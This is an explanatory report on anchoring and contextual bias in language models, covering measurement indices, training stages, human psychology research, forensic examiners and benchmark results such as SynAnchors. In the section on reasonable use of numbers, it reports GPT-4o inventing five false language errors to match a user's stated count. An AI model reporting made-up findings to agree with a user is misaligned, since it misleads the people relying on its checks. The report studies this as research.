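# Anchoring and contextual bias in language models, and whether human-feedback training reduces them

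## Anchors, context and the stages of training

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting what text comes next. When asked "What was the age of Mahatma Gandhi when he died?", it will give a number. If the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 79." comes before the question, the answer tends to be closer to 79, even though the slot machine has no bearing on Gandhi's age. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) used this pair of prompts. The effect is called anchoring, the name psychologists gave to its human counterpart. In *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships*, people's estimates of Gandhi's age averaged 71 after a low number and 79 after a high one.

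The 79 is an anchor, a number or answer in the prompt that carries no evidence about the question but may pull the reply toward itself. The bare question is the control prompt. Anchoring bias is the shift of an estimate or judgment toward the anchor, measured from the answer to the control prompt rather than from the truth. Gandhi died at 78. If a model answers 72 to the bare question and 77 when the slot machine sentence is added, the anchor has made it more accurate, but the five-year shift is still anchoring bias because the added sentence gave no evidence about his age at death.

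Whether a number carries evidence depends on how the prompt presents it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives models the same high and low numbers, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. Moving toward the random number is a bias, but moving toward the reference figure is reasonable when the model's own answer is uncertain. A model that already has the exact answer could reasonably ignore both.

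Many experiments fall in between. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) uses two formats. In one, the model must first judge whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and only then estimate the number. People who ask such questions usually avoid absurd figures, so 2,500 could pass for a weak hint. The slot-machine format is the cleaner test because a number from a slot machine can't pass for a hint, though it is less like anything a user would type.

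### Two ways to mishandle context

Anchoring belongs to a wider family of effects that has no agreed name. "Contextual bias" is one candidate, but it has no settled definition in this literature. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, use it for features that someone attaches to one option in a choice and that change the model's pick without changing the option's quality, such as a claim that a research paper has 12,000 GitHub stars. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) describes answers that change with theoretically irrelevant context in terms of invariance rather than bias.

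Even the term "irrelevant" is imprecise. *Llama See, Llama Do* considers various statements that might precede an unfinished sentence about which continent Greece is on: that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia, that Greece is in Asia. All of them are irrelevant by the usual definition, since none contains the information needed for a correct answer, but nobody would expect them to have the same effect.

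Here, contextual bias means any change of answer that comes from parts of the prompt that should not matter (order, wording, hints, irrelevant text), or from neglect of parts that should. These two errors need opposite remedies.

An example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish anchoring from contextual bias. The model has to complete "The capital of Germany is", and the researchers record how adding a sentence before this prompt changes the model's logit for "Berlin", the raw score from which it computes the word's probability.

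| Text placed in front | What it is | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | The answer itself | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Same pattern, another country | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | A random word | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Irrelevant, longer | −2.3 |
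| The capital of Germany is Munich. | A false rival answer | −2.6 |

The sentences about computers lower the score for "Berlin", although they should not affect it. The longer one lowers it almost as much as the false statement about Munich does. This is the error of using irrelevant text, and it occurs here even though the sentences contain no rival answer for the model to copy.

Models can also neglect the context they are given. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines 2,588 cases in which small models received a passage containing the answer and still failed. At every model size, most of the failed replies had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The share ranged from 61 to 100 per cent, depending on the model. Automated rules sorted the failures, so these percentages are rough, but the pattern is clear.

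A model can also use the right passage but reason badly about it. *CL-bench Life* (2026) classes these errors as "Context-Misused" and finds them more common than "Context-Ignored" errors. A model that misjudges how later messages between a landlord and a tenant bear on earlier ones has reasoned badly, not neglected the text. Calling that mistake a contextual bias would make the term cover most wrong answers.

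The Munich sentence is a harder case because it is both relevant and false. Whether a model should follow it depends on the job. A program that answers from a company's documents should probably defer to them, but a fact-checker should not. This choice can even determine whether training appears to help or hurt. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of how models use context, finds that instruction tuning (training on example instructions and answers) is associated with better results on conflicting and irrelevant passages from a dataset called DRUID, where the right response to a conflicting passage is often to abstain, but with worse results on conflicting passages from another dataset, CounterFact. One explanation is that tuned models may be more critical of unreliable statements, which would be useful in most settings but lowers their scores on CounterFact.

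### Measuring the pull

Almost all anchoring experiments follow a pattern in which the researcher asks one question in three versions: a control prompt, the same prompt with a low anchor, and the same prompt with a high anchor. In the Gandhi question, the low anchor was 64. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so researchers often repeat each version and compare typical values. Huang and colleagues repeated each version a hundred times. Some studies drop part of the pattern; *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for instance, compares a control with a single anchored version.

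The usual measure comes from psychology. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first collected estimates from people who saw no anchor, then set the anchors for a second group at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. That way the anchors were low and high by the standard of what people already believed. The anchoring index that goes back to their work is

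(median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose a model is asked how many bridges cross a certain river, with anchors of 20 and 120, and its median answer is 50 after the low anchor and 80 after the high one. The median answers are 30 apart and the anchors are 100 apart, so the index is 0.3. The index is 0 if both anchors produce the same median answer, and 1 if the median answers are as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if the model simply repeated the number it saw.

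A weakness of the formula is that it leaves out the control prompt. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, a study of people, gives a version for a single anchor, which divides the distance from the control answer to the anchored answer by the distance from the control answer to the anchor. If the control answer for the bridges is 60, this gives (80 − 60) ÷ (120 − 60), or 0.33, for the high anchor and (50 − 60) ÷ (20 − 60), or 0.25, for the low one. The high anchor had the stronger effect, which the single figure of 0.3 doesn't show. The two-anchor index can also miss a large change entirely. If any number in the prompt raised the model's answer from 60 to 80, both anchored medians would be 80 and the index would be zero.

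Researchers also calculate anchoring in different ways. Jhang takes logarithms of the answers and the anchors, so a doubling counts the same whatever the size of the quantity. With this method, the bridge figures give 0.26. The food-risk study uses raw numbers on the grounds that logarithms distort the data. Huang and colleagues drop the minus sign, so an answer pushed away from the anchor counts as much as one pulled toward it.

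The rest of the set-up matters too, perhaps more. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) computed the index for 2,430 combinations of model, standing instructions, anchor distance, way of delivering the anchor, question and rule for outliers. Experiments on people generally give values between 0 and 1, according to *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*. Vaccaro's values ranged from below 0, where answers move away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro presents this range to illustrate how much room a researcher has to find a preferred result, and explicitly not as an estimate of how strongly models anchor. Even so, comparing an index of 0.3 for one model in one study with 0.5 for another model in another study doesn't show which model is more biased. A comparison of training methods has to hold the questions, anchors and wording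 fixed.

### From base model to assistant

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage rewards something different. The first produces the base model, which learns only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts it to make the token that came next in the source text more probable. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the training material as a massive portion of the web, together with books, code, academic papers and encyclopedias, totaling trillions of tokens. A base model given the Gandhi question may answer it or continue with more quiz questions, since web pages do both. All training after this stage is called post-training.

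Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, usually comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good answers written by people or other models. This teaches it to answer instructions rather than continue the text. SFT provides no direct signal about bad answers, because the examples contain only answers to imitate.

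Preference-based training supplies that signal. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. It gives each answer a score r, and in the common form the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point means about 73. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximize is

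average reward − β × divergence from the starting model,

with β setting the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model can drift toward strange text that happens to score well. Note what earns the reward. It is a prediction of human preference, and correctness enters only as far as the people who compared the answers noticed it and cared about it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the same kind of comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. For each pair, with A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one, it minimizes

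−log σ(β × [log(π(A) ÷ π₀(A)) − log(π(B) ÷ π₀(B))]),

where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer and π₀ the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The loss falls as the model comes to favor A over B more strongly than the copy did.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop as RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The check might compare a final number with the known solution or run a program against its tests. The Gandhi question could be an RLVR exercise, with one point for 78 and none for any other number.

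The labels on released models don't reliably show which of these methods were used. "Instruction-tuned" should mean SFT, but developers also use "Instruct" for models that have had much more training. "Aligned" describes a goal that any of these methods may serve. "Trained with human feedback" should mean that people's comparisons shaped the model, though another model sometimes makes the comparisons. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models, which appear in several anchoring studies, went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO, with a reward model to select training answers but no reinforcement learning loop. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 were trained on R1's written answers by SFT alone. So if an Instruct model anchors less than its base model, the difference is the combined effect of all the training stages. The preference-based part may have caused all of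 the reduction, caused none of it, or increased anchoring.

To isolate the effect of the preference-based stage, a researcher needs to test the model just before and just after it, using both the control prompt and the anchored prompt each time. Suppose that before the stage the model answers 60 bridges to the control prompt and 80 to the prompt with an anchor of 120, and that afterwards it answers 75 and 85. The gap between the two answers has halved, from 20 to 10. Someone who looked only at the anchored prompt would see the answer move closer to the anchor and wrongly report more anchoring. The exact question is therefore whether the preference-based stage changes this gap.

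## Anchoring in people and how far the comparison holds

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in people. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among people who saw it stop at 65. That gives an anchoring index of (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

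An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from that result, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8.

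Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the anchoring index in a 1995 study. It averaged about 0.5 over fifteen questions, so the typical answer moved by about half the distance between the anchors. The effect tended to be larger on questions where people were less confident in their answers.

### Size and reliability

Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, collected the individual answers from 96 anchoring studies, with 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people on 412 questions. They found no evidence of publication bias, and unpublished studies showed effects as large as published ones. By contrast, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found extensive publication bias, but the anchoring effect remained large after they allowed for it.

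The average effect in Schley and Weingarten's analysis is 0.825 standard deviations. If the estimates in a high-anchor group and a low-anchor group follow bell curves of equal width, a random member of the high-anchor group will give a higher estimate than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72 per cent of the time. About 94 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Schley and Weingarten report smaller or null effects when the anchor is a random number, when it appears nearby but people aren't asked to make a comparison, and when the study offers incentives. The famous wheel-of-fortune experiment is therefore not typical, because its anchor was a random number.

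Expertise does not remove the effect. The book chapter *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which prosecutors' sentencing demands influenced trial judges who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

It is much less clear that some people are more prone to anchoring than others. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined how consistently existing tasks measure a person's susceptibility. Most tasks had very low reliability, so a person who moves far toward the anchor on one question may well ignore it on the next. This matters for research on models, which often ranks them by susceptibility using a handful of questions. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, which is impractical with people, but repetition doesn't show that the ranking would hold for new questions.

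### Four explanations

Röseler and colleagues note that no theory of anchoring is generally accepted, partly because findings contradict each other and replications have failed. Four explanations matter most for the comparison with models.

Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move toward a more plausible answer, and stop too soon. This fits the multiplication task well, since the students had to start from some partial result, but it is less convincing as a general account. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports in its subtitle no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor.

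Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed selective recall instead. Someone asked whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 79 considers the possibility that he died at 79, which brings to mind facts that fit, such as photographs of a frail man with a walking stick. Those facts are still in mind when the person estimates his age at death. The theory explains why a number has little effect when people don't have to compare it with anything. However, Štěpán Bahník reported in 2021 that anchors do not activate examples associated with their value, which the theory assumes they do.

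Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor distorts how people use the response scale, not what they believe about the thing they are judging. After someone has thought about the weight of a raccoon, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, so they choose a lower number for a giraffe even though they picture the same giraffe. If this is right, the effect should disappear when people answer on a different scale, for example by naming another animal of the same weight. However, Bahník has reported anchoring without scale distortion.

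In the fourth explanation, proposed by Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman in 2018, people do stop adjusting early, but this is a rational use of limited thinking time. In their model, the mind starts at the anchor and takes a series of random steps that tend toward plausible values. Each step removes part of the remaining error but takes time. Suppose the anchor starts a person 40 points too high, and each second of thought halves the error, to 20, 10, 5 and then 2.5. If a second of thought is worthwhile only when it removes more than 4 points of error, the third second is worthwhile because it removes 5. The fourth would remove only 2.5, so the best policy is to stop with an error of 5. The model predicts less anchoring when errors have serious consequences and more when time is valuable. Schley and Weingarten's finding on incentives fits this prediction, but the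 payments in the 1974 experiment made no difference.

### Contextual bias among fingerprint examiners

"Contextual bias" has a more settled meaning in forensic science than in research on language models. It refers to the effect that information not required for an examination has on the examiner's judgment. The best-known evidence comes from the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror. In a 2006 study with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, five experienced fingerprint examiners each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. They were told, falsely, that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and were asked to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Three said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

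The study had only five examiners, and none of them re-examined old prints without the misleading story. Dror and Charlton's follow-up included that comparison. Six examiners each looked again at eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, half of the pairs with added context such as a suspect's confession. Six of the 48 decisions changed, four with the added context and two without it, so some of the inconsistency was ordinary variation.

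Forensic science defines irrelevance more narrowly than most tests of language models do. A confession is good evidence of guilt, but it has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. If it sways the fingerprint examiner, the court in effect counts the confession twice. A model that grades an essay can make the same error if a note about the author's reputation changes the grade. By contrast, a slot machine's number has no bearing on any part of the question about Gandhi. In forensics, contextual bias also doesn't include neglect of relevant text, as it does for language models in this report.

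### Similar answers, uncertain process

Models often move in the same direction as people on the same kind of task. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted the wheel experiment for six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The study calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent, then averaged the answers using those probabilities as weights. In most cases the average was higher with an anchor of 65 than with an anchor of 10. None of the models had been tuned to follow instructions, so the effect in these models does not depend on human feedback.

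Jacowitz and Kahneman's participants moved more toward the anchor on questions where confidence was low, and Owusu and Feldman also link anchoring in models to low confidence.

Models may have read about the original experiments, which makes such tests harder to interpret. The question about African countries appears in many textbooks and articles, often with the results. A model that answers 45 after seeing 65 could be repeating the published finding, while another model might recognize the test and give the correct figure. For that reason, Valencia-Clavijo left this question out of the overall results and asked instead about Asian, South American, English-speaking, French-speaking and EU countries, with several pairs of anchors. The new questions address memorized answers but only partly address a memorized format, because the prompts still give a chance number, ask whether the true figure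 is higher or lower, and then request an estimate.

The effects also differ in size. The median shift across Valencia-Clavijo's six models was 7.17 percentage points, against 20 for Tversky and Kahneman's participants. These figures come from different questions, five for the models and one for the people, so the comparison cannot show that people anchor more. Other research suggests models can exaggerate human effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated a large number of published psychology and management experiments with language models and reproduced many of the original findings, but often with larger effects. Binz and Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3 gave human-like answers to several classic problems but could go badly wrong after small changes to the wording.

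Vaccaro puts the typical human anchoring index at 0.3 to 0.6, and the model values in that study spread well beyond this range in both directions. The difference between models and people is smaller than it looks, because the human range describes typical effects, while each model value comes from one question under one set of conditions. Human results also vary widely between experiments.

Even if anchors shifted models' and people's estimates by the same amount, this would not show that the same process caused both shifts. Valencia-Clavijo removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the candidate answers' scores. In Gemma 2B, the high anchor usually contributed more than the low one. In GPT-Neo 125M, it often contributed less, although both models' estimates usually rose. The measure averages over all 101 answers, so it gives little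 information about why a particular answer gained, but it shows that models can shift in the same direction while responding differently to the anchor.

### Which explanations could apply to a text predictor

The insufficient-adjustment explanation assumes a starting point and a series of steps away from it. A model that answers immediately writes no such steps. Its layers process the prompt one after another, but only internal measurements could show whether this processing starts near the anchor and moves away. The explanation makes more sense for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because that text may begin with the anchor and adjust it.

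The argument from limited thinking time applies less well to language models. A model performs roughly the same computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard, and it gains nothing by finishing early. A trade-off between accuracy and time arises only if the model can choose how long to reason and its training penalizes length.

Selective recall is easier to apply to language models. The words in a prompt affect which facts a model draws on, so a high anchor could give more weight to facts that suggest a high answer. Researchers could test this by asking the model to list relevant facts before it gives an estimate, and checking whether the list changes with the anchor. They could also test for scale distortion by checking whether an anchor in meters shifts answers in meters but not answers in feet. That result would probably mean that the model's information about the object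 had not changed. But copying digits from the anchor would produce the same result, so this test alone could not establish scale distortion.

Language models may also anchor because they are trained to predict text, an explanation that none of the human theories provides. In ordinary writing, the same number or a similar one often appears soon after the first. For example, a question about whether a river has more than 100 bridges is more likely to precede an answer of 80 than 3. A model that has learned this pattern will move toward the anchor just by predicting text well. Its training text also contains many estimates by people who were anchored, and it may have learned to reproduce those.

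A number mentioned in passing, with no comparison, has little or no effect on people's estimates. If the same number shifts a model's estimates as much as an explicit comparison does, copying becomes a more likely cause than selective recall.

The main reason to call the effect a cognitive bias is practical: researchers can borrow psychology's tested questions, control conditions and list of circumstances that strengthen or weaken the effect. The label becomes misleading when readers assume that the human explanation or remedy also applies to models. Asking people to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong makes sense if they have recalled one-sided facts, but there is no obvious reason it would help if a model simply tends to repeat numbers. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, uses "anchoring" only to describe behavior, which is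 as much as the evidence above supports.

### When following the number is reasonable

A simple formula gives the distance an answer should move toward a number that carries evidence. Suppose someone has an estimate m and hears a number a from another source. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is

m + w × (a − m), where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²).

Here σ is the typical error of the person's own estimate and τ is that of the source. The weight w is the fraction of the distance from that estimate to the source's number that the answer should move, and the single-anchor version of the index measures this fraction. If a model's own estimate is 60 bridges and an equally reliable user suggests 120, w is 0.5 and the model should answer 90. If the 120 came from a slot machine, it carries no information, so w is 0, the answer should stay at 60, and an index of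 0.5, which was ideal with the reliable user, would show a large bias.

The formula also weakens the argument from uncertainty. w grows with σ, so anyone who takes the number as a hint should move further toward it when unsure. People and models both do this, but it would be evidence of a shared bias only if they did it with numbers they had every reason to ignore.

Much of the research on people includes numbers that may be relevant to the question. Röseler and colleagues class anchors as random, unexplained, relevant to the question, or generated by the participant. In one of their examples of a relevant anchor, participants are told that the television was invented in 1900 and then asked when the telephone was invented. A prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison is a mixed case because it may reflect both knowledge of similar sentences and a wish for a severe one.

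Numbers in real prompts usually have some purpose, so it is reasonable for a model to treat a user's figure as evidence unless the context shows otherwise. But a model can also simply make its answer agree with the figure. Yang gave six models short passages from student essays and told them that each contained a specific number of language errors, which was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. The stated numbers therefore differed by 4 between versions, and the numbers of errors reported by four GPT and Claude models differed by 3.28 to 3.74 on average. As Yang acknowledges, the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from imitation or from obedience to the instruction.

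When a user says that a passage has six errors, a model has good reason to look again, but not to invent errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one genuine error when the prompt gave no number. When told that there were six, it repeated that correction and added five false ones. The stated number had little effect on the two Gemini models in the study, changing the number of errors they reported by 0.14 and 0.21, but this did not make them more accurate. Even when the prompt gave the correct total, they reported on average over two errors too few.

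## Anchoring in estimation questions put to language models

The most direct way to test a language model for anchoring is to ask it for numbers it is unlikely to know. Huang and colleagues built a set of 100 such questions, called SynAnchors, and put them to eleven finished models. They wrote a few seed questions by hand and used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to generate more in the same style. They kept only questions whose answers they could check and models were unlikely to have memorized. For example, the height of the Eiffel Tower is too familiar, so the set includes a question about how much the tower shrinks in winter (about 15 centimeters).

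Sixty of the questions use the comparison format, like the one about Norway's fjords. One asks how much water commercial avocado growing uses each year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic meters, and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. Some of these questions have no correct answer. For example, one asks how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, and its "true value" is a typical price of $15.50.

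In the other forty questions, an unrelated number comes first. For example, the question about the Eiffel Tower follows a statement that "your phone" has 514 notifications. In both formats, the instructions ask for only a number and forbid refusals.

### How SynAnchors scores an answer

For each comparison question, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers after the high anchor and 100 after the low one, and dropped the highest and lowest 15 per cent. They count a question as anchored if the difference between the groups is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and the anchoring index exceeds 0.4, the bottom of the range they cite for people. The avocado anchors are 7.2 apart, so the two median answers must differ by more than 2.88. This format has no control prompt.

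The unrelated-number questions do have a control prompt. Here the measure is the average relative change,

mean of |anchored answer − control answer| ÷ control answer,

and a question counts as anchored if the change is significant and this average exceeds 0.2.

This second measure ignores the direction of change and includes ordinary variation between runs. Suppose a model answers 80 half of the time and 120 the other half, and the anchor has no effect. A quarter of the pairs will go from 80 to 120, a change of 50 per cent, and a quarter from 120 to 80, a change of 33 per cent. The average change over all pairs is 21 per cent, which is above the threshold. The significance test would usually rule out this case, but with 100 pairs a real shift of only 10 would usually pass the test, even if the answers moved away from the anchor.

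The two thresholds also differ greatly in size. If a model's control answer for the Eiffel Tower is 15 centimeters, a change of 3 centimeters reaches the threshold, although that is less than 1 per cent of the distance to 514. For a comparison question, the shift has to reach 40 per cent of the distance between the anchors.

### Results for eleven models

| Model | Share of all questions anchored | Comparison: share anchored | Comparison: anchoring index | Unrelated number: share anchored | Unrelated number: relative change |
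|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 60.5% | 50.0% | 0.500 | 61.1% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 57.1% | 47.7% | 0.618 | 67.5% | 0.623 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 51.1% | 63.0% | 0.606 | 34.2% | 0.230 |
| Phi-3.5 mini Instruct | 46.3% | 58.6% | 0.590 | 36.8% | 0.299 |
| Falcon3 7B Instruct | 42.4% | 38.5% | 0.389 | 45.0% | 0.332 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0.463 | 35.0% | 0.233 |
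| GPT-4o mini | 37.0% | 48.3% | 0.475 | 20.0% | 0.164 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 34.7% | 38.3% | 0.394 | 29.0% | 0.270 |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 36.7% | 0.340 | 12.8% | 0.114 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning on) | 25.0% | 31.7% | 0.278 | 15.0% | 0.112 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning on) | 22.0% | 33.3% | 0.321 | 5.0% | 0.080 |

Every model anchored on more than a fifth of the questions. The larger models generally anchored less than the smaller ones, and the two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, anchored least. GPT-4o and the reasoning models anchored much less often after an unrelated number than after a comparison, even though the threshold for unrelated numbers was easier to reach.

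The figures for the smallest models are less reliable than they look because Huang and colleagues left out any question on which a model gave too few usable answers. The published percentages are consistent only if the comparison result for Qwen2.5 0.5B is based on two questions, one of them anchored. The same calculation gives 26 usable comparison questions for Falcon3 and 29 for Phi-3.5. The overall shares therefore combine the two question formats in proportions that differ between models.

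The reasoning models anchored on only slightly fewer of the 60 comparison questions than GPT-4o, with 20 for Qwen3 and 19 for DeepSeek-R1 against 22 for GPT-4o. On unrelated numbers, DeepSeek-R1 anchored slightly more often than GPT-4o. Qwen3's comparison results rest on 30 answers per question rather than 100, so a difference is less likely to reach significance. DeepSeek-R1 also generated many of the questions, which may make them more familiar to it than to the other models. The gap between the reasoning models and the 7B and 8B models is much larger, but those models differ in size and training data as well as in reasoning. Comparing Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off would have been a better test of the effect of reasoning.

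Huang and colleagues also used a language model to check whether DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it more often on the questions where it had anchored. Huang and colleagues suggest that reasoning dilutes the anchor with other information. DeepSeek-R1 may also both discuss the anchor and rely on it when it has little other information.

A more basic problem is that a high index on the comparison questions may reflect sensible use of the anchors rather than bias. The comparison anchors in SynAnchors lie between half and twice the true value, so a model with no other information could repeat the anchor and never be wrong by more than a factor of two. That is a good result for an obscure question, such as one about avocados.

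### Tracing the effect to early layers

To find where in the network the anchor takes effect, Huang and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, on ten questions where it had anchored. Their method, causal tracing, has three runs:

- The clean run processes the prompt normally and records the model's internal state at every token and layer.
- The corrupted run adds random noise to chosen tokens, such as the anchor or the word "higher", which garbles the information they carry.
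- The restored run keeps the noise but puts back one recorded state, at one token and one layer.

The importance of that state is

D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. If putting the state back brings the probabilities close to those of the clean run, the second term is small and the score is high.

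In the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had high scores in the attention modules, which move information between tokens, but only before the middle layers. The model's own answer to the first question, "higher" or "lower", hardly mattered. The unrelated numbers had a weaker effect, which also faded in the later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is still combining tokens into words and phrases.

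That conclusion goes beyond what was measured. Attention can copy information about the anchor to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, restoring the anchor at its original position changes little, even if the copy keeps influencing the estimate through all the later layers. The tracing therefore shows where the anchor's original position stops mattering, which could be well before the model arrives at a number. It also covers only one model and only questions on which that model anchored, with no comparison to questions on which it didn't. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach by ranking a large set of components and the connections between them.

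### Seven attempts at a remedy

Huang and colleagues tried seven remedies on two models. The table gives the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Add a relevant background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to rethink its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
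| Fine-tune it on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| DoLa, lower layers | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| DoLa, higher layers | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Ask it to set its own criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

DoLa chooses the next token by contrasting an early layer's predictions with the final layer's. It reduced the total only slightly for Qwen2.5 and raised it for Llama, although it should help if anchoring occurs in the early layers.

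The largest reduction came from asking the model how it would judge the question without a reference value. The model wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning and then answered again. On comparison questions, the anchored share fell from 38.3 to 19.0 per cent for Llama and from 43.3 to 34.5 per cent for Qwen2.5. On unrelated-number questions, it rose for both models, from 35 to 50 per cent for Qwen2.5. This increase is hard to interpret because the measure counts any change as anchoring. If the extra reasoning makes answers more variable, the score rises even when the anchor has no more influence.

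Background facts may have failed simply because they can put another large number in the prompt. For example, one question asks how much plastic packaging British homes throw away, and the added fact is that Britain has about 27.8 million households, which is also useful for working out an answer. With background facts added, the share of unrelated-number questions on which Llama anchored rose from 29.0 to 62.2 per cent.

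The fine-tuning result probably understates the effect of the training. Huang and colleagues retested the models only on questions outside the training set, then combined those results with the old scores for the training questions, so any improvement on the retested questions looks smaller in the combined figure.

None of the seven remedies came close to removing the effect. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou, 2024) found that telling GPT models to ignore the hint or to reason step by step didn't come close either.

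### One experiment in 2,430 versions

SynAnchors asks many questions but keeps most of the set-up fixed. Vaccaro did the reverse, with only five questions and a large number of set-ups. The experiment crossed:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three versions of the standing instructions: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none
- three distances for the anchors
- three ways to deliver the anchor: in a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidentally
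- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers: keep them or drop them

Multiplying these gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 combinations, each with its own anchoring index. The outlier rule affects only the analysis, so the design needs 1,215 sets of answers.

Because the indices ranged from below 0 to above 1, a researcher could support almost any conclusion by choosing which set-ups to report. With one set-up from each model family, the researcher could truthfully report that three unrelated models all anchor like people, that none of them anchor, or that their answers move away from the anchor. Any of these findings would seem to hold across models, which Vaccaro calls an illusion of robustness. This is a real danger in a field where another run takes seconds and costs pennies.

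Some of the extreme values may come from how the index is calculated. If chance alone makes the two median answers differ by 5, this adds 0.05 to the index when the anchors are 100 apart, but 0.5 when they are 10 apart. Small anchor distances therefore produce very high and very low values even when the model behaves much the same. The choice of the five questions may also matter, since an anchor shouldn't shift the answer to a question the model can already answer correctly. The published results give only the overall spread, so they don't show which choices affect the index most.

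The wording of a prompt can also make a model more likely to use the anchor. Lou's template contains a warning that the hints may be irrelevant, but it also contains an instruction to make an educated guess "based on the provided information", and it begins the model's reply with nearly the same phrase. This wording gives the model some reason to use the hint, so an anchoring result from this template doesn't show how the same model would respond to a number mentioned in passing.

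The SynAnchors figure of 34.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was measured in one set-up and could be quite different in another. The differences between models are more trustworthy because all the models received the same prompts, though even the ranking might change under other instructions.

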